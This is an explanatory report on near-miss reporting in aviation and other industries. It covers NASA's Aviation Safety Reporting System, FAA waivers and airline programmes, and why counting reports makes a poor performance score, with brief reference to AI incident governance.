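# Near-miss reports: learning from them versus judging performance by them

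## What a near-miss report is and why its two uses conflict

A near-miss report describes an event that could have caused harm but did not. Pilots, air traffic controllers, nurses, train crews and plant operators write them. The original purpose is to let someone work out what nearly went wrong and change something before the same fault injures anyone. Civil aviation in the United States has collected such reports nationally since the 1970s. Nuclear power, the chemical industry, construction and health care have their own systems, and researchers have begun to call for similar ones in AI.

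A regulator or a board may also want to use the reports to judge whether an organisation is getting safer. Because the reports are dated and far more numerous than accidents, it is tempted to use their total as a score. The people who write the reports can foresee this, and what they expect to happen to a report affects whether they write it. Aviation and medicine have long had this problem. Licensed private regulators of AI (private bodies that a government authorises to oversee AI developers and can remove from the role) would have it too if a government graded them on such totals, which no law now does.

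### Near misses, precursor events and the duty to report

One evening in late February 2023, an air traffic controller at Boston's Logan airport told the pilot of a Learjet, a small business jet, to wait. The pilot instead began to take off while a JetBlue airliner was coming in to land on an intersecting runway. The JetBlue pilots pulled up and avoided a collision, Fortune (2023) reported. This is a near miss in the everyday aviation sense. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes a near miss more generally as an almost complete progression of events that needed only one more to become an accident, which at Boston would have been the JetBlue landing.

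A precursor event is an event that often comes before a serious accident, whether or not it causes harm. The Learjet's unauthorised take-off would have been a precursor event even if the airfield had been empty. Near misses are a kind of precursor event that the Academy considers particularly severe.

A reporting system needs a threshold for how minor an event can be and still count. Some bodies, including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reserve the word "precursor" for events above a set severity, while others collect every small departure from normal. The National Academy of Engineering warned that a high threshold misses dangerous events that nobody anticipated, while a low one overwhelms staff with false alarms. It added that a precise definition may be impossible for a new or immature technology. This concern applies to AI, where definitions differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident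 Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts events in which harm nearly occurred, whereas the European Union's AI Act defines "serious incident" mainly by harm that did occur.

The law requires a mandatory report once an event meets a set threshold, while a voluntary report is one that no law requires. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that mandates generally cover severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. One likely reason is that mandatory near-miss reporting would be difficult to enforce, because a crash is hard to conceal but an unreported near miss may leave no trace for an inspector to find. Voluntary reporting also covers the larger share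 of incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

### What learning needs and what judging needs

Someone who wants to learn from an event asks what happened, why, and what to change. Radar can show that a jet moved when it should have waited, but only the pilot can explain whether he misheard the instruction, expected a different one, or was busy with a checklist. Each answer calls for a different remedy, so the useful part of the report is often an admission. According to NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, accidents are a poor source of this information because investigators have to reason backwards from incomplete facts, and even when a crew member survives, the consequences of admitting an error often prevent a timely and accurate account. Incidents happen more often, and the crew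 is available to explain them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers, is based on this reasoning.

Learning from near-miss reports depends little on how many are filed. A single candid account of a confusing runway sign can be reason enough to replace it. Learning isn't harmed if ten crews report that sign and nobody reports another, or if one airline files three times as many reports as its neighbour.

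Judging, which here means any use of reports to set penalties, scores, rankings, bonuses or licences, has the opposite requirements. The narrative hardly matters, but the counts must be comparable across organisations and years, so everyone has to use the same definition, look equally hard and report equally willingly. Judging also requires a denominator, such as the number of flights or patients, which most reporting systems do not collect.

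There are still decent reasons to judge performance by near misses. Dekker and Laursen observe in the health-care magazine PSQH that very safe systems have so few serious incidents that nobody can demonstrate learning by counting them. Precursor events are plentiful, and the National Academy of Engineering lists tracking safety trends among their proper uses. An organisation that tracks a trend can easily go on to set a target for it. In August 2023 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced in *Close Calls and the New York Times* that it and the industry were pursuing "a goal of zero serious close calls". Anyone checking progress towards that goal has to count the close calls that came to light.

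Reports can also work well for accountability. Wei and Heim cite research on American laws that require firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average, possibly because they deterred careless practice. But these reports are mandatory, and victims can complain whether or not the firm reports the breach. Even so, where a state exempted encrypted data, companies used the exemption to avoid reporting thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key.

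Wei and Heim conclude that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite design choices. People won't submit reports to a voluntary channel that leads straight to the regulator if they expect to be fined for them. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems. They also find agreement in the literature that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses, given that no harm resulted.

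### What a count of reports consists of

The trouble with using the total as a score is easiest to see in a formula. An event turns into a report only if somebody notices it and then somebody reports it:

reports = events × probability of detection × probability of reporting

The last term is the reporting rate, the share of detected events that people report. Commentators on safety statistics often confuse it with the number of reports.

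Suppose an airline has 100 near misses a year. Its crews and instruments detect 80% of them, and staff report 75% of those detected, which gives 100 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 reports. The next year, the regulator starts scoring airlines on their report totals, with lower totals counting as better, and the reporting rate falls to 30%. The airline now has 100 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 24 reports. Its score has improved by 60% although its safety has not changed, and 56 detected events go unreported, up from 20.

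| What happens | Events | Detected | Reported, of those detected | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80% | 75% | 60 |
| Scoring makes staff hold back | 100 | 80% | 30% | 24 |
| The airline really becomes safer | 40 | 80% | 75% | 24 |
| Danger doubles while staff hold back | 200 | 80% | 30% | 48 |
| The airline detects more | 100 | 96% | 75% | 72 |

An airline may file only 24 near-miss reports because it has cut its near misses by more than half, or because its staff have stopped reporting many of them. Reports can fall from 60 to 48 even when an airline has become twice as dangerous. If an airline instead buys better monitoring, it learns more about its hazards, but its count rises to 72 and it looks worse. That gives managers a reason to monitor less, which is harder to detect than suppressing reports because nobody conceals anything.

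The arithmetic makes the scored airline look better than it should, because it treats all events alike and people do not withhold reports at random. Wei and Heim cite evidence that a lack of confidentiality may skew the types of event people report, as well as the overall rate. If staff withhold the embarrassing or serious events first, the 24 remaining reports are a less representative sample as well as a smaller one.

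In 2023, New York Times reporters searched NASA's database and found about 300 accounts of near collisions involving commercial airlines in the latest twelve months available, a number that had more than doubled in a decade. But the reports are voluntary and nobody independently corroborates them. The article, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *Airplane incidents have occurred at an alarming rate*, left open whether safety had worsened or people had reported more. Readers can conclude that danger doubled only if they know that detection and reporting stayed constant.

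Occasionally there is an outside estimate of the share of events that get reported. Wei and Heim cite one for collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, about 91% of which reach the FAA's reporting systems. At that level, better detection and reporting together could raise the count by at most a tenth, so a large rise would have to come from more collisions. A large fall could still mean either fewer collisions or worse detection and reporting. Most near misses have no such estimate because making one requires a second, independent record of the events.

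With AI, even how to count events is unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many separate deployments. A single flaw in a widely used model could count as one incident or 10,000. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents, so counting incidents like those still depends on people's willingness to report them.

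### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Two generalisations from the 1970s cover this pattern. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, stated his in *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a paper on British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give his original formulation, that an observed statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell went further in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), first presented in 1974. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor.

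Goodhart's law predicts that the number of near-miss reports will stop tracking safety once it is used to judge performance. Campbell's law also predicts that judging performance this way will damage safety, because nobody learns from the events that go unreported. One of Campbell's examples is similar to the airline above. Some American cities judged their police departments by the share of crimes solved, and officers could raise that share by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only after they had solved the case. Nobody else kept a record of the complaints, so this was hard to check.

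Both laws are generalizations that may have exceptions. Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal, and he named some indicators that seemed fairly resistant to distortion, such as the census and the cost-of-living index. How much a given score reduces a given kind of reporting has to be established with evidence, and it probably depends on the size of the stakes and on whether outsiders can check the count.

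### Three ways to use a report against someone

"Using a report against someone" can mean punishing a person, suing or fining a firm, or scoring an organisation on its report totals. These use different parts of the report, so a protection against one may not prevent the others.

A near-miss report can be used to punish someone only if that person can be identified. An employer might dismiss a nurse who reported her own dosing error, for example, or a prosecutor might charge an air traffic controller. The usual defences are confidentiality and de-identification, which means removing anything from a report that could reveal who made it or whom it concerns. A just culture is a rule that honest mistakes go unpunished but gross negligence and deliberate violations do not, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) puts a version of it into aviation law. People still disagree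 about where to draw the line and who should draw it, and Denmark and the Netherlands have had contrasting experiences.

Someone suing or fining a firm needs to know what the report says, but not who wrote it. A plaintiff can use an old near-miss report to argue that the firm knew about the hazard and did nothing. The protection against this is a legal limit on who may obtain the report and whether a court may admit it as evidence.

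Scoring an organisation requires only its name and the number of reports. An airline might, as promised, remove pilots' names from reports and discipline nobody for an honest mistake. Suppose the regulator then publishes a ranking of airlines by reports per 10,000 flights, with the lowest rate first. Pilots are at no greater risk of punishment than before, but the chief pilot now has a bonus or a contract that depends on the ranking. He can lower the total without threatening anyone by reading the definition of a near miss narrowly, lengthening the form, or asking crews to settle small matters among themselves. Many crews will go along because they don't want to cost their colleagues money. De-identification does not prevent this, since a ranking of airlines has to include their names.

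European aviation law appears to have the same gap. The regulation covers both mandatory and voluntary reports. SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, summarises it as protecting reporters and the people mentioned in reports. An airline's yearly total of reports mentions nobody, so this protection does not appear to cover it. That leaves open whether the regulation's separate rules on the appropriate use of information would stop an authority from ranking airlines on such totals.

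The pressure can arise without a formal score. Wei and Heim note that regulators themselves sometimes avoid asking for incident reports because they believe a large number would reflect badly on them.

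## NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and its limited immunity

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. The aircraft hit a mountaintop in northern Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and had barely cleared the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for passing such a warning to pilots at other airlines.

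### Why the FAA handed the reports to NASA

From 1968 to 1971 the FAA ran an earlier programme for reporting near mid-air collisions, at first with immunity for those who reported. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a law-journal history, recounts that the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, that reports then fell sharply, and that the FAA ended the programme because it was receiving too little to be useful. He gives no figures and relies on testimony to Congress from people who were defending immunity. But the FAA drew a similar lesson in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the circular that launched its next attempt. The agency wrote that people's willingness to report depended largely on its ability to keep them anonymous, and that fear of enforcement probably kept many incidents from being reported.

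The new programme covered incidents after 30 April 1975. If anyone involved in a violation sent the FAA a written report within five days, the FAA would not discipline anyone involved. The waiver did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It was more generous than the one pilots have today. However, the reports went to an office at FAA headquarters, and reporters could request anonymity on the form only "to the extent permitted by law".

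Most aviation organisations opposed a reporting system run by the FAA. Eisenbraun writes that they believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data in its earlier near-miss study. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association recounts that the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told the FAA that someone else would have to receive the reports. The union suggested NASA, which already had researchers studying human error in aviation and had no power to fine or ground anyone.

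NASA took over on 15 April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) barely changed the waiver, keeping the five-day limit and still protecting everyone involved in a reported incident. But NASA would now remove the names from reports before the FAA saw them. Pilots' and controllers' associations agreed to recommend the system to their members once the FAA had accepted two further changes, which removed the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft from the database.

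Reports rose about tenfold, according to Eisenbraun. The immunity was nearly the same before and after, so a promise not to punish was evidently not enough when reports went to the regulator itself. The comparison can't separate the effect of NASA's confidentiality from that of the associations' support, because both began at the same time.

Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months. Of the 1,407 that were relevant to air safety, more than 99% identified the reporter. This suggests that reporters trusted NASA a good deal, although they also had a practical reason to give their names, because without an address they could not get the receipt that proved they had reported.

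### How NASA handles a report

A pilot fills in a form online or on paper. The identification strip at the top has his name, address and telephone numbers. Below it he describes what happened, why he thinks it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. NASA stamps the arrival date on the report, and two analysts read it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, many of them retired, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

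The analysts first look for accidents and crimes. NASA sends accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), crime reports to the Department of Justice, and both to the FAA. These are the only reports that leave NASA with the reporter's name attached. The analysts also look for hazards that need fixing quickly. They combine multiple reports of the same event into one record, then choose which records to analyse fully for the public database and give the rest only a broad classification.

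If a report is unclear, an analyst telephones the reporter. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and the analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. These calls would be impossible in a fully anonymous system, so NASA needs to know for a short time who wrote each report.

When the analyst has finished, NASA returns the identification strip to the pilot as a stamped receipt. NASA keeps no copy, so the receipt is the only proof that he filed a report. NASA also deletes anything else in the text that might identify him or the other people involved, checks the coding, enters the record in the database and destroys the original.

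NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so it alerts an organization that can, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA. In the 1970s, a pilot was approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night when a controller gave him a heading and cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet. He asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before he learned that it was 4,800 feet. He landed safely and wrote to NASA. His was the second such report from Las Vegas, and NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure there. The events resembled those before the TWA crash, except that this time reports of the near misses reached someone who could act on them.

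In the first three months, NASA sent 130 alerts and received 108 replies, and Billings reported that action was under way on 70 of them. By April 2026, NASA had sent more than 8,150 alerts.

### What the immunity covers

A pilot who reports to NASA has two separate protections. One is a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, which bars the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, except where it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA can still open a case about the same event using evidence from other sources, such as a controller who saw the mistake on radar.

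The other protection applies in exactly that situation. It is a waiver of sanction, meaning a promise not to impose a penalty for a reported violation. The current terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), also known as Advisory Circular 00-46F. The FAA will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate".
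2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the person lacks qualification or competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of aviation law in any enforcement action during the five years before the event.
4. The person proves that he sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he became aware of it or should have.

The promise does not mention revocation, the complete loss of a certificate, and it does not cover air traffic controllers, who have their own programme. It applies only to the penalty, so the FAA may still formally find that the pilot broke the rules.

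Captain Richard Merrell's case shows how that works. On 19 June 1994 he was climbing out of Los Angeles in command of a Northwest Airlines flight, with instructions to stop at 17,000 feet. The controller then cleared another aircraft, American Airlines flight 94, to climb to 23,000 feet. Merrell thought the clearance was his and read it back, which should have let the controller correct him. But flight 94's pilot was reading it back at the same moment, and that transmission blocked Merrell's completely, without the buzz that usually reveals an overlap. Merrell heard no correction and kept climbing. The controller noticed and ordered him back down, but by then he had reached 18,200 feet and lost the standard separation from other traffic.

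Merrell filed his report to NASA in time. The FAA agreed to waive any sanction but still pursued a finding that he had violated its rules. An administrative law judge upheld the finding. The NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals against the FAA, overturned it, reasoning that people inevitably make mistakes and that Merrell had followed the procedure that should have exposed his mistake. The FAA appealed to the D.C. Circuit, which ruled in its favor in *Garvey v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1999) and sent the case back to the NTSB. The court held that the NTSB had to accept the FAA's interpretation of its own rules, under which a pilot who mishears a clear instruction and can't explain why is presumed careless.

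The two sides spent years on a case in which the FAA had waived any penalty at the outset. The finding of violation still mattered because it makes a pilot ineligible for the waiver if he commits another violation in the next five years. The FAA also feared that without such findings, any pilot could escape responsibility by saying he had misheard.

Courts have also had to decide what "inadvertent" means. In September 2011 Richard Boeta flew a small jet from Texas to Florida through airspace where controllers keep aircraft only 1,000 feet apart vertically, instead of 2,000. Operators need special authorisation to fly there. A previous operator of the jet had given up its authorisation four months earlier, and nobody had told Boeta. FAA inspectors met him when he landed, and the FAA later suspended his certificate for 60 days. He had reported to NASA within ten days, but the NTSB refused him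 the waiver because he had chosen not to check the aircraft's authorisation before the flight.

The Fifth Circuit judges in *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016) started from a comparison another court had made in 1982. Someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who balances the cup on the edge of a table has not, even if he didn't want it to spill, because he chose to put it there. Two of the three judges thought Boeta's mistake was inadvertent and cancelled his suspension, partly because pilots would be less likely to report if they did everything the programme asked and still did not get the promised protection. The third judge thought Boeta had reason to doubt the authorisation and that failing to check it was like leaving the cup on the edge.

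To get the waiver, a pilot has to prove that his violation was inadvertent. In AOPA's *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*, the aviation lawyer Mike Yodice warns that the FAA has sometimes interpreted that word narrowly. It has argued, for example, that a pilot who strays into temporarily restricted airspace after skipping his pre-flight briefing doesn't qualify, because he skipped the briefing deliberately. A pilot therefore can't be sure that the waiver will cover him. This uncertainty probably discourages few reports, because filing may gain him a waiver and the FAA can't use the report against him unless an accident or a crime is involved.

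### The dispute of 1979

The original waiver was much broader. The FAA had 45 days after an incident to ask NASA whether anyone had reported it. If someone had, the FAA dropped its investigation of everyone involved, including people who had not reported it.

On 16 March 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish the waiver, which he called "blanket immunity". He said that during 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but had been unable to take another 116 because of the waiver. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Under Bond's plan, reports would stay confidential and the FAA would punish only violations it learned about from other sources. He argued that reporters no longer needed a waiver because NASA had shown that it could protect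 people's names.

His critics replied at a House subcommittee hearing on 3 April. John Winant, who chaired NASA's advisory committee for the system, credited the waiver with most of the system's success. The system had by then received 16,000 reports in less than three years, more than 11,000 of them about human error. John Leyden, president of the controllers' union, predicted that controllers would be very reluctant to report candidly if doing so could implicate a colleague or a pilot. In a report that June, the advisory committee added that discouraging reports could distort the data as well as reduce it, because immunity mattered more to some groups than to others.

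Another concern was that pilots would misunderstand the change. John Burton, the subcommittee's chairman, doubted that the average pilot, already suspicious of the FAA, would understand that his report was still confidential without the waiver. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association soon made this mistake, declaring that no pilot would provide details of an incident if the FAA could then build a case on them. Bond's proposal would not have allowed the FAA to do that. Legal protection may do little to encourage reporting if people misunderstand it.

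Bond answered that the FAA would lose little if reports did decline. His regional directors had told him unanimously that NASA's reports contained no significant information that the FAA did not already have, and much of what they contained was nearly a year old and impossible to verify. He added that six in ten reports of human error came from observers or third parties, who did not necessarily need protection.

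The evidence that the waiver seriously obstructed enforcement was weak. Burton calculated that about 28% of the halted cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA about them within the 45 days. Staff at the reporting system checked about 3,300 FAA inquiries and found that only 175 matched a report on file. In 21 of those, the waiver did not apply, and FAA officials had apparently dropped the cases because they didn't know the rules.

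Bond postponed his plan and negotiated a compromise with the advisory committee. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1979) set out the new terms, which took effect on 1 July. The FAA kept the waiver, but only for the person who reported, and it could now complete its investigation and record a violation. In return, the ban on using NASA's reports for enforcement became a federal regulation. The FAA later relaxed the condition about earlier violations, and its *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, in effect from October 1996, applied that condition only to violations in the previous five years.

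| | FAA programme, 1975 | NASA system, 1976 | From July 1979 | Current terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | FAA | NASA | NASA | NASA |
| Whom the waiver protects | Everyone involved | Everyone involved | The reporter | The reporter |
| Time limit | 5 days | 5 days* | 10 days | 10 days** |
| Effect of an earlier violation | None | None | No waiver if the FAA found one since the programme began | No waiver if the FAA found one in the past 5 years |

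*Or a short notice within 5 days and the full report within 15.
**From the violation, or from when the reporter knew or should have known of it.

### What happened to the reports

The system received about 5,500 reports a year before the change. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives a figure of about 32,000 by 1997, and NASA counted 90,100 in 2014 and 106,087 in 2023. A voluntary system can evidently grow for decades with a limited waiver and with findings of violation still possible. But this growth does not test the critics' prediction, which was about abolishing the waiver, because the FAA never abolished it. The closest thing to a test is the near mid-air collision programme of 1968 to 1971, which lost its immunity and failed.

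The totals are also a poor guide to the effect of the 1979 change. Eisenbraun pointed out at the time that the new rule alone might keep the number of reports up. One report had previously protected a whole crew, but now each member had to file separately, so the same event could produce two or three reports. Filing has also become easier since then, because pilots can report online and airlines can send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems.

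The change seems to have reduced reporting by controllers. They wrote 44.5% of the first 14,000 or so reports, or more than 2,000 a year. The 1979 terms removed them from the waiver and left their treatment to internal FAA directives. In March 1996 they filed 83 of 2,568 reports, or about 3%, according to the NASA newsletter issue *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons* (1996). From 2001 to 2011 they never sent NASA more than 1,689 reports directly in a year, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

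This fits Leyden's prediction about controllers and the advisory committee's warning about distortion, and the rising total alone would not have shown it. It isn't proof, because the government's dismissal of more than 11,000 striking controllers in 1981 must have affected reporting too, and a single month in 1996 is a small sample.

The waiver's importance to pilots is also uncertain. A study from the time of the dispute found that only about 3% of reports concerned matters on which the FAA might take enforcement action, and AOPA calls it a myth that most people report to get immunity. But pilots often cannot tell whether they have broken a rule or whether anyone noticed, so they may file as a precaution. NASA then receives reports it would otherwise have missed, even if the FAA never opens a case. The airline that gave out blank forms was encouraging this kind of precautionary filing. Bond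 saw it as an abuse, but it is close to ideal for learning about hazards.

NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. It received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695 of those, private and other general aviation pilots 1,418, flight attendants 1,302, and controllers 266, or about 3% of the month's reports.

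NASA appears to have protected reporters' confidentiality throughout. *ASRS marks 1 million reports* (Wood, 2012) quotes Linda Connell, then NASA's director of the programme, as saying that NASA had never violated a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports over 36 years. The FAA also said in its 2021 circular that there had been no breach under NASA's management. Both agencies have an interest in saying so, but a pilot whom the FAA had punished on the basis of his own report would have had good reason to make it public.

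### Why NASA's counts cannot serve as a score

NASA warns users of its database that the number of reports on a subject does not show how often such events happen. In the formula given earlier, NASA knows roughly the number of reports, but not the probability of detection or the probability of reporting.

The number of reports NASA receives is an unreliable measure of safety. If both pilots and a controller write about the same incident, NASA receives three reports. Other reports describe only a hazard, such as a confusing sign or an error on a chart. Volume also depends heavily on how easy it is to report. When the FAA introduced a separate programme for controllers and passed the reports on to NASA, it produced 8,474 reports in 2010, five times the highest number that controllers had sent NASA directly in any year of that decade. The amount of air traffic matters too. NASA's total intake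 fell by 39%, from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

An airline could raise its report count by handing out blank forms, so rewarding high counts instead of low ones would not help. Nobody could audit the count, because NASA does not verify the reports it receives and destroys the originals.

To rank airlines, NASA would have to record which airline each report came from. Pilots and controllers agreed to support the system in 1976 only if airlines' names were removed from the database, so recording them would break the agreement that persuaded people to send reports.

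## Airlines' own reporting and disclosure programmes

NASA's database leaves out airlines' names, so an airline that wants to learn what is going wrong in its own cockpits and hangars needs reports it can read itself. Its employees must then trust both an employer who can dismiss them and a regulator who can suspend them. The FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) is meant to make that trust possible. A companion scheme, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, covers violations by the airline itself, which avoids a fine if it reports the violation and fixes the problem.

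### How a committee handles an employee's report

American Airlines began the first ASAP in 1994. Each programme needs a signed agreement between the airline, the FAA and usually a union, and covers one group of employees, such as pilots or mechanics. By January 2009 there were 172 agreements, 66 of them for pilots, according to *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

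If a pilot reports that he climbed past his assigned altitude, the report goes to a committee with one member each from the airline's management, the union and the FAA. They decide whether it qualifies for the programme, investigate, and choose a remedy, such as extra training. They have to agree, but the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the circular that contains the current rules, explains that a decision need not be any member's first choice as long as every member can accept it. If they cannot agree about an apparent violation, or about a pilot's medical fitness or qualifications, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report.

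Once the committee accepts the report and the pilot completes any remedy, the FAA takes no action against him. This protects pilots more than the waiver for those who report to NASA, which still lets the FAA record a violation. Until October 2015, the FAA sent the pilot a warning notice or a letter of correction if it also had evidence of the event from another source.

The committee rejects reports of reckless or intentional violations, and it may reject a report of a mistake that the same person has made before and had corrected. It also rejects reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, and the FAA and the airline may use everything in those reports against the employee. If a report is rejected for recklessness alone, the FAA may use only the basic facts, such as the flight number and the apparent violation, to start its own investigation.

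The airline faces a similar limit. It may not discipline the pilot based on his report, but it may do so based on evidence it obtained independently. Pilots and managers have fought hardest over this rule.

### Disclosures by the airline

An airline that discovers its own violation, perhaps because a mechanic missed an inspection, can disclose it to the FAA. Under the current terms, in the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), the FAA accepts the disclosure if five conditions hold:

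1. The airline notified the FAA within 24 hours of detecting the violation, and before the FAA learned of it in some other way.
2. The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
3. It does not cast doubt on whether the airline is qualified to operate.
4. The airline immediately stopped the conduct that caused it.
5. The airline has developed, or is developing, a "comprehensive fix" that satisfies the FAA and includes a later audit to check that it worked.

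The FAA takes no action over a disclosure that it accepts. If it rejects one, it may use the entire contents as evidence, so an airline that discloses takes a greater risk than most employees do. *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2014) reports that, despite this risk, 98% of the airlines that fly under the FAA's rules for scheduled and large commercial carriers had taken part since 2008.

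The two programmes overlap when an employee's report reveals a violation by the airline. The FAA member of the committee then knows about the violation, which would normally make it too late for the airline to disclose it, but the FAA makes an exception. Without the exception, an airline could lose its protection whenever a mechanic reported a violation candidly, and managers would have a reason to discourage reports.

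Russell Mills, a political scientist who studied the FAA's programmes, argued in an interview for Federal News Network's *Lessons learned from collaboration at FAA* that airlines gain from disclosure only if the FAA would otherwise punish them, so removing the threat of a fine also removes the incentive to disclose. Offering protection therefore encourages disclosure only if inspectors can find violations without the airlines' help.

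### What Part 193 keeps from the public

A report that brings no penalty from the regulator can still be published in a newspaper or used in a lawsuit. Congress allowed the FAA to withhold voluntarily submitted safety information, and the FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) implemented that power through a regulation, 14 CFR Part 193.

eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*, the government's online text of the rule, lets the FAA protect a type of information only if it finds that people provide it voluntarily, that it concerns safety or security, that it helps the FAA do its job, that disclosure would discourage people from providing it, and that withholding it is consistent with the FAA's safety duties. The FAA refuses Freedom of Information Act requests for protected information, but may share it with another agency that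 needs it for safety or security and promises in writing to protect it. If the FAA gets the same information from another source, the copy from that source is not protected.

Under Part 193, the FAA must still release information if a judge orders it to, and the rule does not cover copies in the airline's own files, where most ASAP reports are kept. On 27 August 2006, a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. In the litigation that followed, a federal judge upheld an order to release Comair's ASAP reports. According to *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine *AeroSafety World*, he reasoned that Congress could have made ASAP reports confidential but had never done so.

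The Foundation responded by asking for legislation. The Foundation and others estimated that voluntary disclosure programmes would lose about 98% of their information if participants faced prosecution and penalties. The article gives no calculation for this figure, and the people who estimated it were campaigning for protection, so it is better evidence of their worry than of how much reporting would fall.

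Nor does Part 193 stop a regulator from grading an airline on its disclosures, since it restricts only what the FAA may reveal.

### Why pilots at four airlines stopped taking part

Delta's pilots withdrew from ASAP in December 2006. In late 2008 the pilots' programmes at American Airlines, US Airways and Comair came up for renewal and lapsed. All the airlines and unions involved said they supported ASAP, but they disagreed about what an airline may do to a pilot who has admitted a mistake.

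The dispute at Delta was over remedies. The airline required some pilots who had filed reports to take check rides, in which an instructor examines their flying. Managers told the DOT Office of Inspector General that the union wanted a "hands-off" policy and thought it wrong even to interview a pilot about his report. The airline considered check rides training, but many pilots saw them as punishment because they would have avoided the examination by not reporting.

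At American, the union wanted the agreement to limit discipline when the airline had learned of an event from other sources, and the airline refused. NBC DFW, a Dallas television station, reported that the union accused American of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses.

These disputes could close a programme because the FAA still treated ASAP as an experiment. Each agreement expired after two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to continue. William Voss, the head of the Flight Safety Foundation, wanted to abolish the renewals because they made it too easy to derail a programme. Rory Kay, safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, wanted to keep some form of them. He told AeroSafety World that the programmes depended on trust, which had to be rebuilt whenever the people changed.

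Delta and its union announced a revised programme in January 2009, modelled on the one at Northwest Airlines, with which Delta had just merged. American's pilots had theirs back by late March, when the Foundation issued *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009), and US Airways had restored its programme by May. Comair's troubles continued into August 2010, when its mechanics' union left their separate programme, saying it no longer trusted anyone to run the programme according to the rules, as the trade publication AIN reported in *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010).

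The FAA has since removed the expiry dates. Programmes now continue indefinitely with a review every two years, though any party can still leave at any time and for any reason.

The amount of information lost because of the lapses is unknown. Neither AeroSafety World nor the Inspector General gave the number of reports before, during or after them. Pilots could still write to NASA, so some accounts may have gone there instead, but the airline could not use those to question the crew or change their training. Outsiders would have struggled to measure the loss because the reports belonged to the airlines. When the Inspector General's auditors asked to see ASAP records for another purpose, they could not because of the confidentiality terms.

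The lapses show that a promise of no punishment depends on the parties agreeing on what counts as punishment. FAA surveys found a related confusion on the committees. Half of the respondents in 2005 said people perceived ASAP as an amnesty, as did 16% in 2006 and 25% in 2007. The figures are rough, since the 2006 survey had only 12 participants.

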